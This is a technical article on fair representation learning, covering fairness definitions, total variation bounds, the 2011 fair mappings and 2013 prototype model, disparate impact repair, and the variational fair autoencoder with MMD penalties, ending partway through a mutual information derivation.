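# Fair representation learning: removing group membership from data representations

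## What a fair representation is and what it promises

Fair representation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that transform data about people to hide membership in a protected group, such as a sex or an ethnicity, while keeping what is useful for prediction. Researchers developed it for decisions such as lending, hiring and insurance, where a model trained on past records tends to reproduce past discrimination. Zemel, Wu and colleagues gave the idea its usual form in *Learning Fair Representations* (2013). They hoped that any classifier trained on a single transformed version of the data would be fair.

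A bank that decides on loans, for example, has a record X for each applicant, with details such as income, postcode and years in the current job. An encoder is a function that maps X to a new description Z, called the representation, which may be a list of numbers with no obvious meaning or one of a handful of codes. A downstream classifier is any model later trained on Z to predict something, such as whether the applicant will repay. The true answer is the label Y, and the model's output is the prediction Ŷ. S is the protected attribute, and most of the literature considers only two groups, S = 0 and S = 1. Everything below assumes that the classifier receives Z and never X.

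The two aims pull against each other. An encoder that gives every applicant the same code hides S perfectly and is useless, while one that copies X keeps everything and hides nothing. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, write the usual compromise as a weighted sum for the encoder to minimize:

(1 − γ) · L_class + γ · L_fair

L_class measures errors in predicting Y, L_fair measures how much Z still reveals about S, and γ sets the exchange rate between them.

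### Why deleting the column is not enough

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject the obvious alternative of dropping S from the table and training as usual, which they call "fairness through unawareness". Their reason is that data contain redundant encodings, which are other columns that can be used to predict S. Postcode is the standard example, because an address is strong evidence of ethnicity where ethnic groups live apart. Lenders exploited this well before machine learning through redlining, the practice of refusing or limiting financial services to whole neighborhoods because the residents were poor or people of color.

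Data can reveal group membership even when no single column does. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) warn in *Fairness Through Awareness* that group membership can be spread throughout months of online activity. They cite a study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends on Facebook, so deleting this information from his own profile would have done little to hide it.

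In *Discriminatory pricing*, the British charity Citizens Advice reported that people of color may be paying £250 a year more for car insurance than White people. Insurers told the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, that they neither collect data on ethnicity nor use it in pricing. Barakov, Barrett and colleagues at the regulator then analyzed 6.1 million policies in *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*. Because they had no data on policyholders' ethnicity, they used postcodes to match each policy to a census area of about 1,000 to 3,000 residents and took the area's ethnic make-up as a proxy. Average premiums rose with the share of minority residents. In Luton, the difference was almost £300 on a premium of £627. After the researchers adjusted for expected claims costs, age, urban or rural location and type of policy, £28 of that difference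 remained.

So pricing without the column left a large gap. The study cannot settle whether that gap was unfair, because it is descriptive and analyses areas instead of individuals. The answer also depends on the definition of fairness. Someone who wants equal average premiums will object to the £300, while someone who accepts pricing by risk will look at the £28.

### Definitions of fairness

Demographic parity requires positive predictions at the same rate in every group: a bank that approves 40% of male applicants must approve 40% of female applicants. The demographic parity gap measures the departure from this:

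gap = |P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)|

If the bank approves 40% of men and 25% of women, the gap is 0.15.

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive. Suppose 80% of male loan applicants and 60% of female applicants would repay. A bank that knew who would repay, and lent to exactly those people, would have a parity gap of 0.2. Demographic parity therefore rules out the perfect predictor, which Hardt and colleagues consider a serious defect. Their other objection, which goes back to Dwork and colleagues, is that an employer can satisfy parity by hiring qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it hires the same percentage of each. This can happen without malice if the employer has little data on the second group and chooses badly there.

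Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds in its place. It requires Ŷ to be independent of S among people with the same Y. For yes-or-no decisions, this means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. A bank must reject the same share of men and women among applicants who would repay, and approve the same share of each among those who would default. A perfect predictor meets this condition. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires equal rejection rates only among applicants who would repay.

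Equalized odds is only as reliable as the label Y it is measured against. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the example of models that predict reoffending. The data for these models use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, and police patrol some populations more heavily than others. If Y contains discrimination, a classifier can have equal error rates against Y and still pass the discrimination on. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, note that a measure like demographic parity, which doesn't use past decisions, may suit such cases better.

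Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar treatment, without reference to groups. For example, two loan applicants with nearly identical finances should have nearly identical chances of approval. Dwork and colleagues formalize this with a task-specific distance d(x, x′) between any two people. The classifier gives each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and the distributions for x and x′ may differ by at most d(x, x′). Unlike group definitions, which constrain only averages, this protects particular people. However, somebody has to supply d, and for that reason Chouldechova and Roth thought it unclear whether the approach could be made practical.

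The basic promise of a fair representation concerns demographic parity, with a variant for equalized odds.

### Owner, user and regulator

An organization that everyone trusts has little need for fair representations. It could train an ordinary classifier and correct the outputs group by group, and Cerrato and colleagues point out that such corrections are provably optimal where the law allows using S at decision time. In their view, the one advantage unique to fair representations is that they let one party handle fairness while another handles prediction.

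McNamara and colleagues describe the arrangement with three parties. A credit bureau, the data owner, holds X and S and builds the encoder. A bank, the data user, receives only Z, adds its own records of who repaid, and trains any model it chooses. A government authority, the regulator, receives the bureau's fairness guarantees. The bureau does not need to see the bank's labels, because the guarantees cover any prediction task. Cerrato and colleagues describe a variant in which the regulator runs the encoder itself. Dwork and colleagues started from the example of an advertising network that sorted web visitors into 66 market segments, and a credit card company that used the segment to decide which card to show each visitor.

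Splitting the work can lead to worse decisions. McNamara and colleagues measure loss by combining prediction errors with a penalty for unfairness, and define the "cost of mistrust" as the extra loss compared with a single trusted party working from the original data. This cost is zero exactly when the encoder merges only people for whom the trusted party would have made the same decision. It can be large if the encoder merges people who would have received opposite decisions.

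How much protection the owner needs depends on who will use the representation. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, distinguish two kinds of user. The indifferent user wants accurate predictions and does not care whether they are fair, so it will use traces of S whenever they improve accuracy. The hostile user wants to discriminate and will give up accuracy to do it. A limit on how unequally the hostile user can treat the groups also covers the indifferent user, who cannot treat them more unequally than someone who is trying to. Pitassi and Zemel (2019), in *Approaches to Fair Classification*, assume a user who is "unknown, untrusted, un-auditable".

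One fair classifier is therefore weak evidence that the representation is fair. McNamara and colleagues add that a user focused on their own task may even have a reason to test with a weak model, because it makes the data look fair.

### The guarantee

Suppose first that the encoder has achieved invariance: Z is independent of S. Then for any set A of values that Z can take,

P(Z ∈ A | S = 0) = P(Z ∈ A | S = 1)

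A classifier on Z is defined by the set A of values it accepts. Its acceptance rate in each group is the probability that Z lands in A. Because Z is independent of S, this probability is the same in both groups, so the demographic parity gap is zero. This holds for any classifier, whether it is a huge network or a single threshold, and whether it was built in good or bad faith. The classifier may also make random decisions, provided the randomness is independent of S. Under conditional invariance, where Z is independent of S among people with the same Y, the same argument applies within each label, so every classifier on Z satisfies equalized odds. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) states both results.

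The guarantee holds only if the user works from Z alone, so it does not cover a bank that joins Z to the postcodes in its own files.

Exact independence is too much to expect from a trained encoder, so the useful version of the guarantee allows for a shortfall. Write P₀ and P₁ for the distributions of Z in the two groups. Their total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event:

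TV(P₀, P₁) = max over A of |P₀(A) − P₁(A)|

When Z takes finitely many values, this distance equals half the sum of |P₀(z) − P₁(z)| over all values z. For continuous Z, the maximum becomes a supremum. A classifier that accepts the set A has a parity gap of |P₀(A) − P₁(A)|, which cannot exceed the maximum over all sets. Madras and colleagues use this bound as the starting point for training an encoder against an adversary. They also give a version for equalized odds, in which the gap in false positive rates plus the gap in false negative rates is at most the distance between the groups among people with Y = 0 plus the distance among people with Y = 1.

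Many lenders use a score between 0 and 1 rather than a yes-or-no decision. The same bound holds for the difference in average scores between groups, a form that *FairSHAP* (2025) uses. A group's average score equals the share of its members who score above a threshold t, averaged over all t between 0 and 1. Each threshold gives a yes-or-no classifier with a gap of at most TV, so the average gap is also at most TV.

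### A worked example with three codes

Let the encoder assign each applicant one of three codes, with these probabilities:

| Code | Group S = 0 | Group S = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The absolute differences add up to 0.4, and half of that is 0.2, the total variation distance. No classifier on these codes can have a parity gap above 0.2. A bank that accepts only code 1 reaches this limit, approving 50% of one group and 30% of the other. Of the eight possible accept-or-reject rules, four have a gap of exactly 0.2 and four have none. For instance, accepting codes 1 and 3 approves 70% of both groups. The bound describes the worst case, and a given user's gap may be much smaller. But a user can reach the worst case without intending to discriminate. If people with code 1 happen to repay most reliably, a cautious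 bank that ignores S will accept only them and produce the full gap.

The same number governs how well anyone can guess S from Z. The best guesser picks, for each code, the group in which that code is more common, as Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) prove in *Fair Normalizing Flows*. Here that means group 0 for code 1, group 1 for code 3, and either one for code 2. With code 2 assigned to group 0, the guesser is right about 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. The mean of the two, the balanced accuracy, is 0.6. In general,

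best balanced accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

This is because a guesser's balanced accuracy is ½ · [P₀(guess 0) + P₁(guess 1)], which equals ½ · [1 + P₁(guess 1) − P₀(guess 1)], and the maximum difference between the last two terms is TV. McNamara and colleagues equivalently state that the parity gap of any classifier is at most 1 minus twice the lowest achievable balanced error rate. If that error rate is 0.4, the bound is again 0.2.

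Balancing the accuracy matters when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose group 0 makes up 90% of applicants. Most applicants with code 3 then also come from group 0 (18% of all applicants, against 4% from group 1), so the guesser with the best ordinary accuracy guesses "group 0" every time. It scores 90%, the same as without Z, even though the codes carry as much information about S as before.

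A small distance also doesn't guarantee that the ratio of the groups' selection rates is close to 1. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advocates an 80 percent rule, which divides one group's selection rate by the other's. Accepting only code 1 gives a ratio of 30/50, or 0.6, which fails the rule. The ratio can even be zero. If 1% of one group has a code that nobody in the other group has, and the distributions otherwise nearly agree, the distance can be as low as 0.01. Yet a user who accepts only that code rejects everyone in the other group. McNamara and colleagues prove a separate bound for the ratio, which depends on the single value of Z that most strongly indicates membership in one group.

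### Two questions for every method

The guarantee reduces a claim about all future classifiers to a claim about two distributions, so one has to check whether the encoder has brought those distributions together. With three codes, one can read the distance off a table. With a representation of many continuous dimensions, the usual test is to train an attacker, a model that tries to predict S from the finished Z. If the attacker reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.6, the distance is at least 0.2. If it fails, that doesn't put an upper limit on the distance, because a better attacker may succeed. Chouldechova and Roth warned in 2018 that users with more powerful models than the owner's might recover the attribute.

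Once a representation is invariant to S, the only fairness it guarantees in later use is demographic parity between the groups named in S, with all the defects of that criterion when base rates differ. It does not guarantee parity for smaller groups within those groups. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a mapping that equalizes outcomes by HIV status, under which an advertiser may still be able to single out people who have AIDS.

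## 2011 to 2013: fair mappings and learned prototypes

In 2011, Dwork and colleagues proposed separating the data owner from the data user, before anyone had a method for learning fair representations from data. The owner randomly assigns each person an outcome, with probabilities that depend on the person, and the user acts on that outcome. In the advertising example, the outcomes are market segments. In 2013, three of the five researchers and two new colleagues turned this framework into a trainable model.

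### A randomized mapping under a similarity constraint

The mapping must meet the individual fairness requirement, which Dwork and colleagues call a Lipschitz condition. If M(x) is person x's distribution over outcomes, and d runs from 0 (identical treatment) to 1 (no restriction), it reads:

TV(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′) for every pair of people

Without randomness, this condition would be close to useless, because the total variation distance between two fixed outcomes is either 0 or 1. Any two people at a distance below 1 would have to receive the same outcome. Assigning outcomes by probability lets treatment change gradually across the population.

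Many mappings satisfy the condition, including one that gives everybody the same distribution. To choose among them, Dwork and colleagues add a loss L(x, a), which measures how bad it is for the user when person x gets outcome a. The owner then looks for the mapping with the lowest average loss among those that meet the condition for every pair of people. The unknowns are the mapping's probabilities. The average loss and the constraints can be written as linear expressions in these probabilities, so the problem is a linear program and can be solved in time polynomial in the number of people and outcomes.

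Suppose a lender wants to approve Ann and reject Bob, and loses one unit for each wrong decision. If the distance between Ann and Bob is 0.1, their approval probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. The lender's expected loss, (1 − p_Ann) + p_Bob, is therefore at least 0.9. The lender can reach that minimum, for example, by approving Ann 10% of the time and Bob never, or by approving Ann always and Bob 90% of the time.

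If the user applies a further function to the outcomes, even a random one, the combined mapping still satisfies the same inequality. Later processing can therefore reduce the differences between two people but not increase them.

Whether the mapping also gives demographic parity depends on how far apart the groups are. Dwork and colleagues measure this with the Earthmover distance, which treats each group as a pile of earth spread over the space of people and takes the smallest average distance the earth in one pile must move to match the shape of the other. They prove that the largest parity gap any Lipschitz mapping can produce equals this distance, provided d is a true metric with values up to 1. Two groups with nearly the same credit profiles will therefore get nearly equal treatment automatically.

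Parity and the Lipschitz condition are harder to combine when the groups are very different. In one of their examples, almost all members of a small minority have low credit scores, while most of the majority have high scores. Parity requires the minority to see the better loan offer as often as the majority does. The Lipschitz condition then extends the same treatment to majority members with low scores, and the only mappings left give everyone roughly the same mix of offers. Their remedy, which they call fair affirmative action, drops the Lipschitz condition between groups but keeps it within each one. The owner first matches each minority member to a distribution over majority members, keeping the total distance as small as possible, and then solves the linear program for the majority alone.

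One of the framework's two gaps was its need for a metric d, which Dwork and colleagues named as one of its most challenging aspects. They imagined that a regulator might impose the metric or a civil rights organization might propose it, and they wanted it open to public debate. In a 2016 interview for Quanta Magazine, *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair*, Dwork said she still knew of no good way to find one and doubted that people could agree on who is similar to whom. Who counts as similar also depends on the purpose. Dwork noted that discriminating makes sense in advertisements for hair products but is illegal in advertisements for financial products.

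The other gap is that the linear program returns probabilities only for people in the dataset, so it doesn't cover new applicants. Dwork and colleagues sketch a partial answer, which is to give each newcomer the same distribution as the nearest person in the dataset. If everyone is within ε of someone in the dataset, the Lipschitz condition weakens by at most 2ε. But this again requires the metric, and the dataset must contain a close match for every newcomer.

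### The prototype model

Pitassi and Zemel recalled in 2019 that their group first tried to train the encoder against an adversary that predicted group membership S, but alternating between training the two was unstable. They then made the representation Z discrete. With a finite list of codes, they could compute the difference between the groups directly, without an adversary.

The model that Zemel and colleagues published in 2013 has K prototypes, v₁ to v_K. Each is a point in the same space as the records, something like an invented applicant with an income, an age and so on. The encoder compares a real person x with every prototype and turns the distances into probabilities through a softmax:

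M_k(x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j))

With two prototypes at distances 1 and 2, the person belongs to the nearer one with probability 0.73 and to the other with probability 0.27. The representation Z is a single prototype drawn with these probabilities. It differs in an important way from M(x), which is the vector of all K probabilities.

Training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

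L = A_z · L_z + A_x · L_x + A_y · L_y

The parity loss L_z compares the groups. For each prototype, one averages M_k(x) over the training members of each group, takes the absolute difference, and adds up the differences:

L_z = Σ_k |mean of M_k in group 1 − mean of M_k in group 0|

The mean of M_k over a group is the probability that a random member of the group is mapped to prototype k. L_z is therefore twice the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z.

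The reconstruction loss L_x keeps the representation informative about X. The model rebuilds each record as a mixture of prototypes, x̂ = Σ_k M_k(x) · v_k, and L_x is the sum of the squared errors ‖x − x̂‖². Without this term, training would not reward the encoder for keeping information beyond what predicts Y, and Z might contain little that is useful for other tasks.

For the prediction loss L_y, each prototype carries a number w_k between 0 and 1, which is its own estimate of the chance that Y = 1. The prediction for a person is the weighted average

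ŷ = Σ_k M_k(x) · w_k

and L_y is the usual cross-entropy, the sum of −y log ŷ − (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ) over the training data. It penalizes confident mistakes most.

The printed formulas sum L_x and L_y over all training examples, while L_z, the parity loss, can never exceed 2. With tens of thousands of people, L_z would hardly affect the total at the weights the researchers tried. In practice they probably averaged L_x and L_y, as Ren and MacKay (2019) do in *Algorithmic Fairness*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Toronto.

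The model also learns part of the distance function, d(x, v_k) = Σ_i α_i (x_i − v_ki)², where α_i is the weight given to feature i. It learns a separate set of weights for each group because Zemel and colleagues wanted to handle cases in which the same quality means different things in different communities. For example, high grades in economics might predict university success in one community, and excellence in sport might predict it in another. On the Adult income data, the feature whose weight differed most between the sexes was "never married", which had a larger weight for women.

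Because each group has its own weights, the owner must know S for every new person to encode them, and a man and a woman with identical records can receive different representations. The learned distance is also a modest substitute for the metric that Dwork and colleagues had in mind, which was meant to reflect society's judgment about who deserves similar treatment. These weights are chosen only to lower the three losses on past data.

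Zemel and colleagues fitted the prototypes, the w_k and the feature weights jointly using L-BFGS, a standard optimizer that uses recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves. They fixed A_x at 0.01 and searched over 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 for A_y, and over the same values plus 0 for A_z. After training, encoding a new applicant requires only K distances and a softmax, which closes the second gap in the 2011 framework.

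### The experiments

The researchers used three datasets:

| Dataset | People | Attributes | Label Y | Protected attribute S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 20 | Good or bad credit | Age |
| Adult | 45,222 | 14 | Income above $50,000 | Gender |
| Heritage Health | 147,473 | 1,157 | Any days in hospital that year | Age over 65 |

They compared their model with three others. The first was plain logistic regression. The second, fair naive Bayes by Kamiran and Calders, changes the training labels. It ranks the negatively labeled members of the protected group by how likely they are to be positive, then flips the labels of the top ones until both groups have the same share of positives. The third, by Kamishima and co-authors, is logistic regression with a penalty on the statistical dependence between predictions and S.

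Because each method's settings affect the comparison, Zemel and colleagues reported results under two rules for choosing them. One minimizes the demographic parity gap on validation data, and the other maximizes accuracy minus that gap. Under both rules and on all three datasets, the prototype model achieved a very small gap and fairly high accuracy. Fair naive Bayes did well on Adult but much worse on Health. Regularized logistic regression varied less across datasets but did not match the prototype model overall. The prototype model also scored best on consistency, which compares each person's prediction with the predictions for their nearest neighbors.

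The numbers seem reproducible, since *Learning Representational Disparities* (2025) reports a new implementation that matches the accuracy and parity gap on Adult and German credit. It is less clear how impressive they are. The logistic regression baseline may have been weak, because in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), logistic regression on unaltered data did much better than the 2013 baseline in both accuracy and fairness. Heritage Health is also a poor test, because only 15% of the patients went to hospital. A model that predicts "no" for everyone is 85% accurate and has no parity gap. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues reran the prototype model and compared it with their own in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015), and all the classifiers seemed to predict "no" for everyone.

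Zemel and colleagues ran three further tests on the representation itself. In the first, they trained one linear predictor of S on M(x) and another on the raw record without S. On every dataset, the accuracy of the predictor trained on M(x) was much closer to 0.5, the level of random guessing.

In the second, they measured the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any one prototype. On Adult it was 0.0027. With ten prototypes, for example, the total variation distance would be at most 0.0135, so any classifier that sees only the drawn prototype would have a parity gap of at most 1.35 percentage points.

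The third was a transfer test. The researchers deleted age from the Adult records, trained the model as before with gender as S and income as Y, and then trained a new linear predictor to predict age from the vectors M(x). Compared with a linear predictor on the original records, accuracy dropped by less than 7% and the parity gap by more than 97%. This was early evidence that a representation could be used for a task it had not been trained for.

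### Does every classifier become fair?

Zemel and colleagues wrote that an owner could use such a representation to "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier". Whether that is true depends on what the owner hands over.

If the owner draws one prototype per person and releases only that, the claim holds whenever L_z is zero on the population in question, because Z is then independent of S. Ren and MacKay show this using the group means. If the user approves prototype k with probability q_k, a group's approval rate is Σ_k (group mean of M_k) · q_k, which is the same for both groups.

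The same algebra applies when a user receives the full vector M(x), computes a linear score such as ŷ, and cares only about each group's average score. Zemel and colleagues prove this version. They were surprised that their model, which minimizes only a proxy for the parity gap, beat methods that target the gap directly. The algebra makes this less surprising, because the gap in average scores, which is what their formula measures when ŷ is a number between 0 and 1, can never exceed half of L_z. The same bound explains the 97% drop in the transfer test, where the small loss of accuracy is the more informative result.

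However, a bank usually approves or rejects applicants by comparing their scores with a threshold, and groups with the same average score can have different shares above it. In an example from *Fairness Metrics* (2020), the same scores satisfy parity with a cutoff of 0.49 and violate it with a cutoff of 0.55. To guarantee parity at every cutoff, the groups must have the same distribution of scores, not just the same mean. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) calls this requirement strong demographic parity.

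Two prototypes are enough to make the claim fail. Let everyone in group 0 have M₁ = 0.5. In group 1, let half the people have M₁ = 0.9 and the other half 0.1. M₂ is always 1 − M₁. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 on each prototype, so L_z is exactly zero. The approval rates then depend on what the user does:

| What the user receives and does | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Receives one drawn prototype, accepts prototype 1 | 50% | 50% |
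| Receives M, accepts if M₁ is above 0.6 | 0% | 50% |
| Receives M, accepts if M₁ is above 0.4 | 100% | 50% |
| Receives M, accepts if M₁ differs from 0.5 | 0% | 100% |

A user who applies a threshold of 0.6 to an ordinary linear score produces a gap of 50 percentage points without intending to discriminate. A hostile user can produce a gap of 100 points because M₁ reveals everyone's group.

The softmax allows this. Suppose the only feature is income, rescaled to average 0, and the prototypes sit at +1 and −1 with a feature weight of 1. Someone with average income then has M₁ = 0.5, while people at +0.55 and −0.55 have about 0.9 and 0.1. The pattern appears if everyone in group 0 earns the average and group 1 consists of people some distance above and below it. More generally, the parity loss can miss differences in spread between groups with the same mean.

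The 2013 test for leakage would also have missed this leakage. That test fits a linear predictor ŝ = Σ_k M_k(x) · u_k and scores it by how close ŝ is, on average, to the true S. When the group means of M agree, ŝ has the same average c in both groups. The predictor then scores c on group 1 and 1 − c on group 0, which always average 0.5. In the example, an attacker can identify the group every time by checking whether M₁ equals 0.5, but the linear predictor scores no better than chance.

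Louizos and colleagues, who included Zemel and Swersky from the 2013 team, made the same criticism of the parity loss two years later. They pointed out that the penalty could be satisfied even if one group had only assignment probabilities of 0 and 1 while the other had values in between, so information about S could still leak through. When they reran the 2013 model with 50 prototypes, it had the best accuracy and the smallest parity gap of the methods they compared on Adult, but a random forest, which can pick up nonlinear patterns, still found information about S in the representation. Cerrato and colleagues later included the model in a broader set of attacks.

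An owner can avoid the problem by releasing only the drawn prototype, but the draw discards information, and two applicants with identical records can get different decisions. One applicant who applies twice can also get different decisions, a practical drawback that *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) notes for randomized decisions in general. The owner must also draw only once per person and keep the result, because a bank that can request fresh draws for the same applicant can average them and recover M(x). Even a single draw guarantees parity only for the population on which the group means agree, which is one reason *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) disputes the 2013 claim.

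### Open problems and reception

Zemel and colleagues ended their paper by calling for representations richer than a set of prototypes, with many continuous dimensions, which they hoped would improve predictions and transfer better to new tasks. An encoder based on prototypes describes everyone as a blend of a few typical cases, which loses detail.

The other problem was how to handle groups that really differ in the quantity of interest. Their example was university admission, where members of one population might be much more likely to succeed than others. The model could handle a quota that fixed a different share of positive decisions for each group. They thought some control other than quotas or forced equality would be better, but did not have one.

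In their 2019 lecture, Pitassi and Zemel described an "explosion of fairness research" over the previous five years. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where the 2013 paper first appeared, later gave it the *Test-of-Time Award* (2023), a prize for lasting influence. The program chairs credited it with helping to create the field of fairness in machine learning and with introducing a wider community to group and individual fairness. The prototype model remains in use. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) documents the version in AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, and *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) includes it as a baseline.

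## From 2015: matching the groups with variational and kernel penalties

The parity loss of the 2013 model compared only the groups' average prototype probabilities. From 2015, researchers developed penalties that compare the groups' full distributions, even when the representations are continuous. The owner can estimate these penalties directly from data, whereas the main alternative at the time required training an adversary to predict S.

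### Repairing one feature at a time

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues started from the US legal theory of disparate impact, which covers practices that look neutral but produce widely different outcomes across groups, such as requiring a high school diploma for a job. They asked when a dataset makes it impossible for any classifier to break the 80 percent rule.

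Their answer depends on how well one can predict S. Suppose a classifier selects a share β of the disadvantaged group and breaks the rule, so that it selects at least β/0.8 = 1.25β of the other group. Its decisions can double as guesses about S, with "selected" meaning the advantaged group. These guesses are wrong for β of the disadvantaged group and for at most 1 − 1.25β of the other, so their balanced error is at most

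½ · (β + 1 − 1.25β) = ½ − β/8

If no predictor of S has a balanced error this low, no classifier that selects β of the disadvantaged group can break the rule. The threshold is 0.45 for β = 0.4 and 0.495 for β = 0.04, so at the smaller β the guarantee requires S to be almost completely unpredictable. A certificate issued for one value of β therefore does not cover a later user who selects a smaller share of that group. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows that, in the extreme case, a classifier can break the rule at any level with a balanced error arbitrarily close to ½.

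Feldman and colleagues proposed a repair for data that fail the test. It finds each person's rank within their own group on a feature, looks up the value at that rank in every group, and replaces the original with the median of those values. In their invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both receive 625. The order within each group stays the same. A data owner who wants to lose less information can move each value only part of the way toward the median.

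The researchers measured usefulness as the balanced accuracy of predicting Y. Full repair lowered this accuracy from about 74% to 72% on Adult, but from about 72% to 50% on German credit, which is no better than guessing.

The repair handles only ordered features, and it treats each one separately. Chouldechova and Roth describe it as removing pairwise dependence on S. Combinations of features can still reveal the group. Suppose income and savings are either both high or both low for everyone in group 0, while everyone in group 1 is high on one and low on the other. If half of each group is high on each feature, the repair changes nothing, but comparing the two columns identifies everyone's group. The AIF360 toolkit includes the method as "Disparate Impact Remover", in a version that *BiMi Sheets* lists as limited to two groups.

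### A model with S as a separate cause

The Variational Fair Autoencoder, which Louizos and colleagues published in 2015, treats all features together. It builds on the variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained jointly. The encoder turns a record x into a normal distribution over representations z, and the decoder produces an approximation of x from a z drawn at random from that distribution.

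Louizos and colleagues assume that each record has two independent causes. One is the protected attribute s, and the other is a hidden variable z that accounts for everything else. The decoder receives both. For each person, training maximizes

E[log p(x | z, s)] − KL(q(z | x, s) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second, q is the encoder's distribution for this person and p(z) is a fixed standard normal distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ, so this term penalizes the information the encoder puts into z. Because the decoder already has s, storing s in z increases this penalty without improving reconstruction.

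In theory, this should make Z independent of S. However, independence is an assumption about how the data arose, and nothing forces the trained encoder to produce a Z that satisfies it. In *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018), Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus often found a significant correlation between Z and S, and suggested that imperfect optimization and the limits of the networks caused it.

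When Y and S are correlated, a model trained without labels may discard what predicts Y, so Louizos and colleagues added Y to the model. The label and a second hidden variable produce z, and the model also learns to predict Y from z. But a z that predicts Y also carries information about S. In the earlier loan example, with base rates of 80% and 60%, a representation that identifies every repayer must have group distributions at least 0.2 apart in total variation. Louizos and colleagues therefore also penalized the difference between the groups' distributions of Z.

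### Maximum mean discrepancy by hand

That penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the groups' averages for a whole family of functions of z at once. Averages of z itself reveal a difference in location, averages of z² can reveal a difference in spread, and so on. A kernel k(z, z′), which scores the similarity of two points, makes it unnecessary to list the functions:

MMD² = average k within group 0 + average k within group 1 − 2 · average k across the groups

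The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(z, z′) = exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²). It equals 1 when the two points are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, faster for larger γ.

Suppose group 0 consists of two people at z = 0, group 1 has one person at −1 and one at +1, and γ = 1. The averages run over all ordered pairs, including each person with themselves:

- Within group 0, all four pairs have k = 1, so the average is 1.
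- Within group 1, two pairs have k = 1 and two have k = e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018, so the average is 0.509.
- Across the groups, every pair has k = e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368.

MMD² is therefore 1 + 0.509 − 0.736 = 0.773. Both groups have a mean of 0, so comparing their means would show no difference. The linear kernel k(z, z′) = z · z′ also gives an MMD² of zero.

With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD between two populations is zero only if their distributions are identical. If the MMD between the groups is zero, Z is independent of S, and every classifier on Z satisfies demographic parity. A small nonzero MMD does not guarantee that the distributions are close. With γ = 0.01, the same four people give an MMD² of about 0.0003, although the groups are still completely separate, with a total variation distance of 1.

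### What the autoencoder removed

Louizos and colleagues tested the model on the three datasets from 2013 and two others, but showed the results for the first three only as bar charts. Moyer, Gao and colleagues later reran the model on Adult and German credit and reported the numbers in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018). The table uses their figures for those two datasets, with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer in brackets.

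| Dataset | Protected attribute S | Accuracy on S from Z | Accuracy on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Gender | 88.2% (67.5%) | 84.2% (75.2%) |
| German credit | Age | 71.7% (72.5%) | 72.0% (69.5%) |
| Heritage Health | Age over 65 | Above chance for a random forest only | About 85%, by predicting "no" for everyone |
| Amazon reviews | Product category | 53–60% (50%) | 72–85% |
| Extended Yale B faces | Direction of light | 43.5% (random forest), 56.5% (logistic regression) | 84.6% |

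In the face images, S is the direction of the light, which classifiers could identify from the original images about 95% of the time. Removing much of this information raised accuracy in recognizing the person from 78% to 84.6%. Lighting is unrelated to identity, whereas S and Y are correlated in the fairness datasets.

Adult is the most informative fairness test. Louizos and colleagues concluded that their model was the best there at removing S while keeping most of the predictive information, and that the MMD penalty considerably reduced the parity gap. They used logistic regression and random forests as attackers. Moyer and colleagues reproduced the published result with logistic regression, but their neural network predicted gender with 88.2% accuracy.

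An attacker accuracy of 0.882 implies a large worst-case parity gap. Suppose the attacker labels a share t of the smaller group correctly and a share e of the larger group wrongly. Its accuracy is 0.675 · (1 − e) + 0.325 · t, which is at most 0.675 + 0.325 · (t − e), so t − e must be at least 0.64. A hostile bank that accepted exactly the people the attacker assigns to the smaller group would have a parity gap of at least 64 percentage points.

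### Bounding the information about S

Moyer and colleagues considered the MMD penalty somewhat ad hoc and looked for one that follows from the autoencoder's own objective. They penalized the mutual information I(Z;S), which measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about S and is zero exactly when the two are independent. Computing it directly is hard, so they derived an upper bound. The chain rule for mutual information gives

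I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X | S) + I(Z;S | X)

Their encoder sees only X, so once X is known, Z contains nothing further about S. The last term is therefore zero. The middle term is the reduction in uncertainty about X that Z provides to someone who already knows S. With H for uncertainty (entropy), this gives

I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − H(X | S) + H(X | Z, S)

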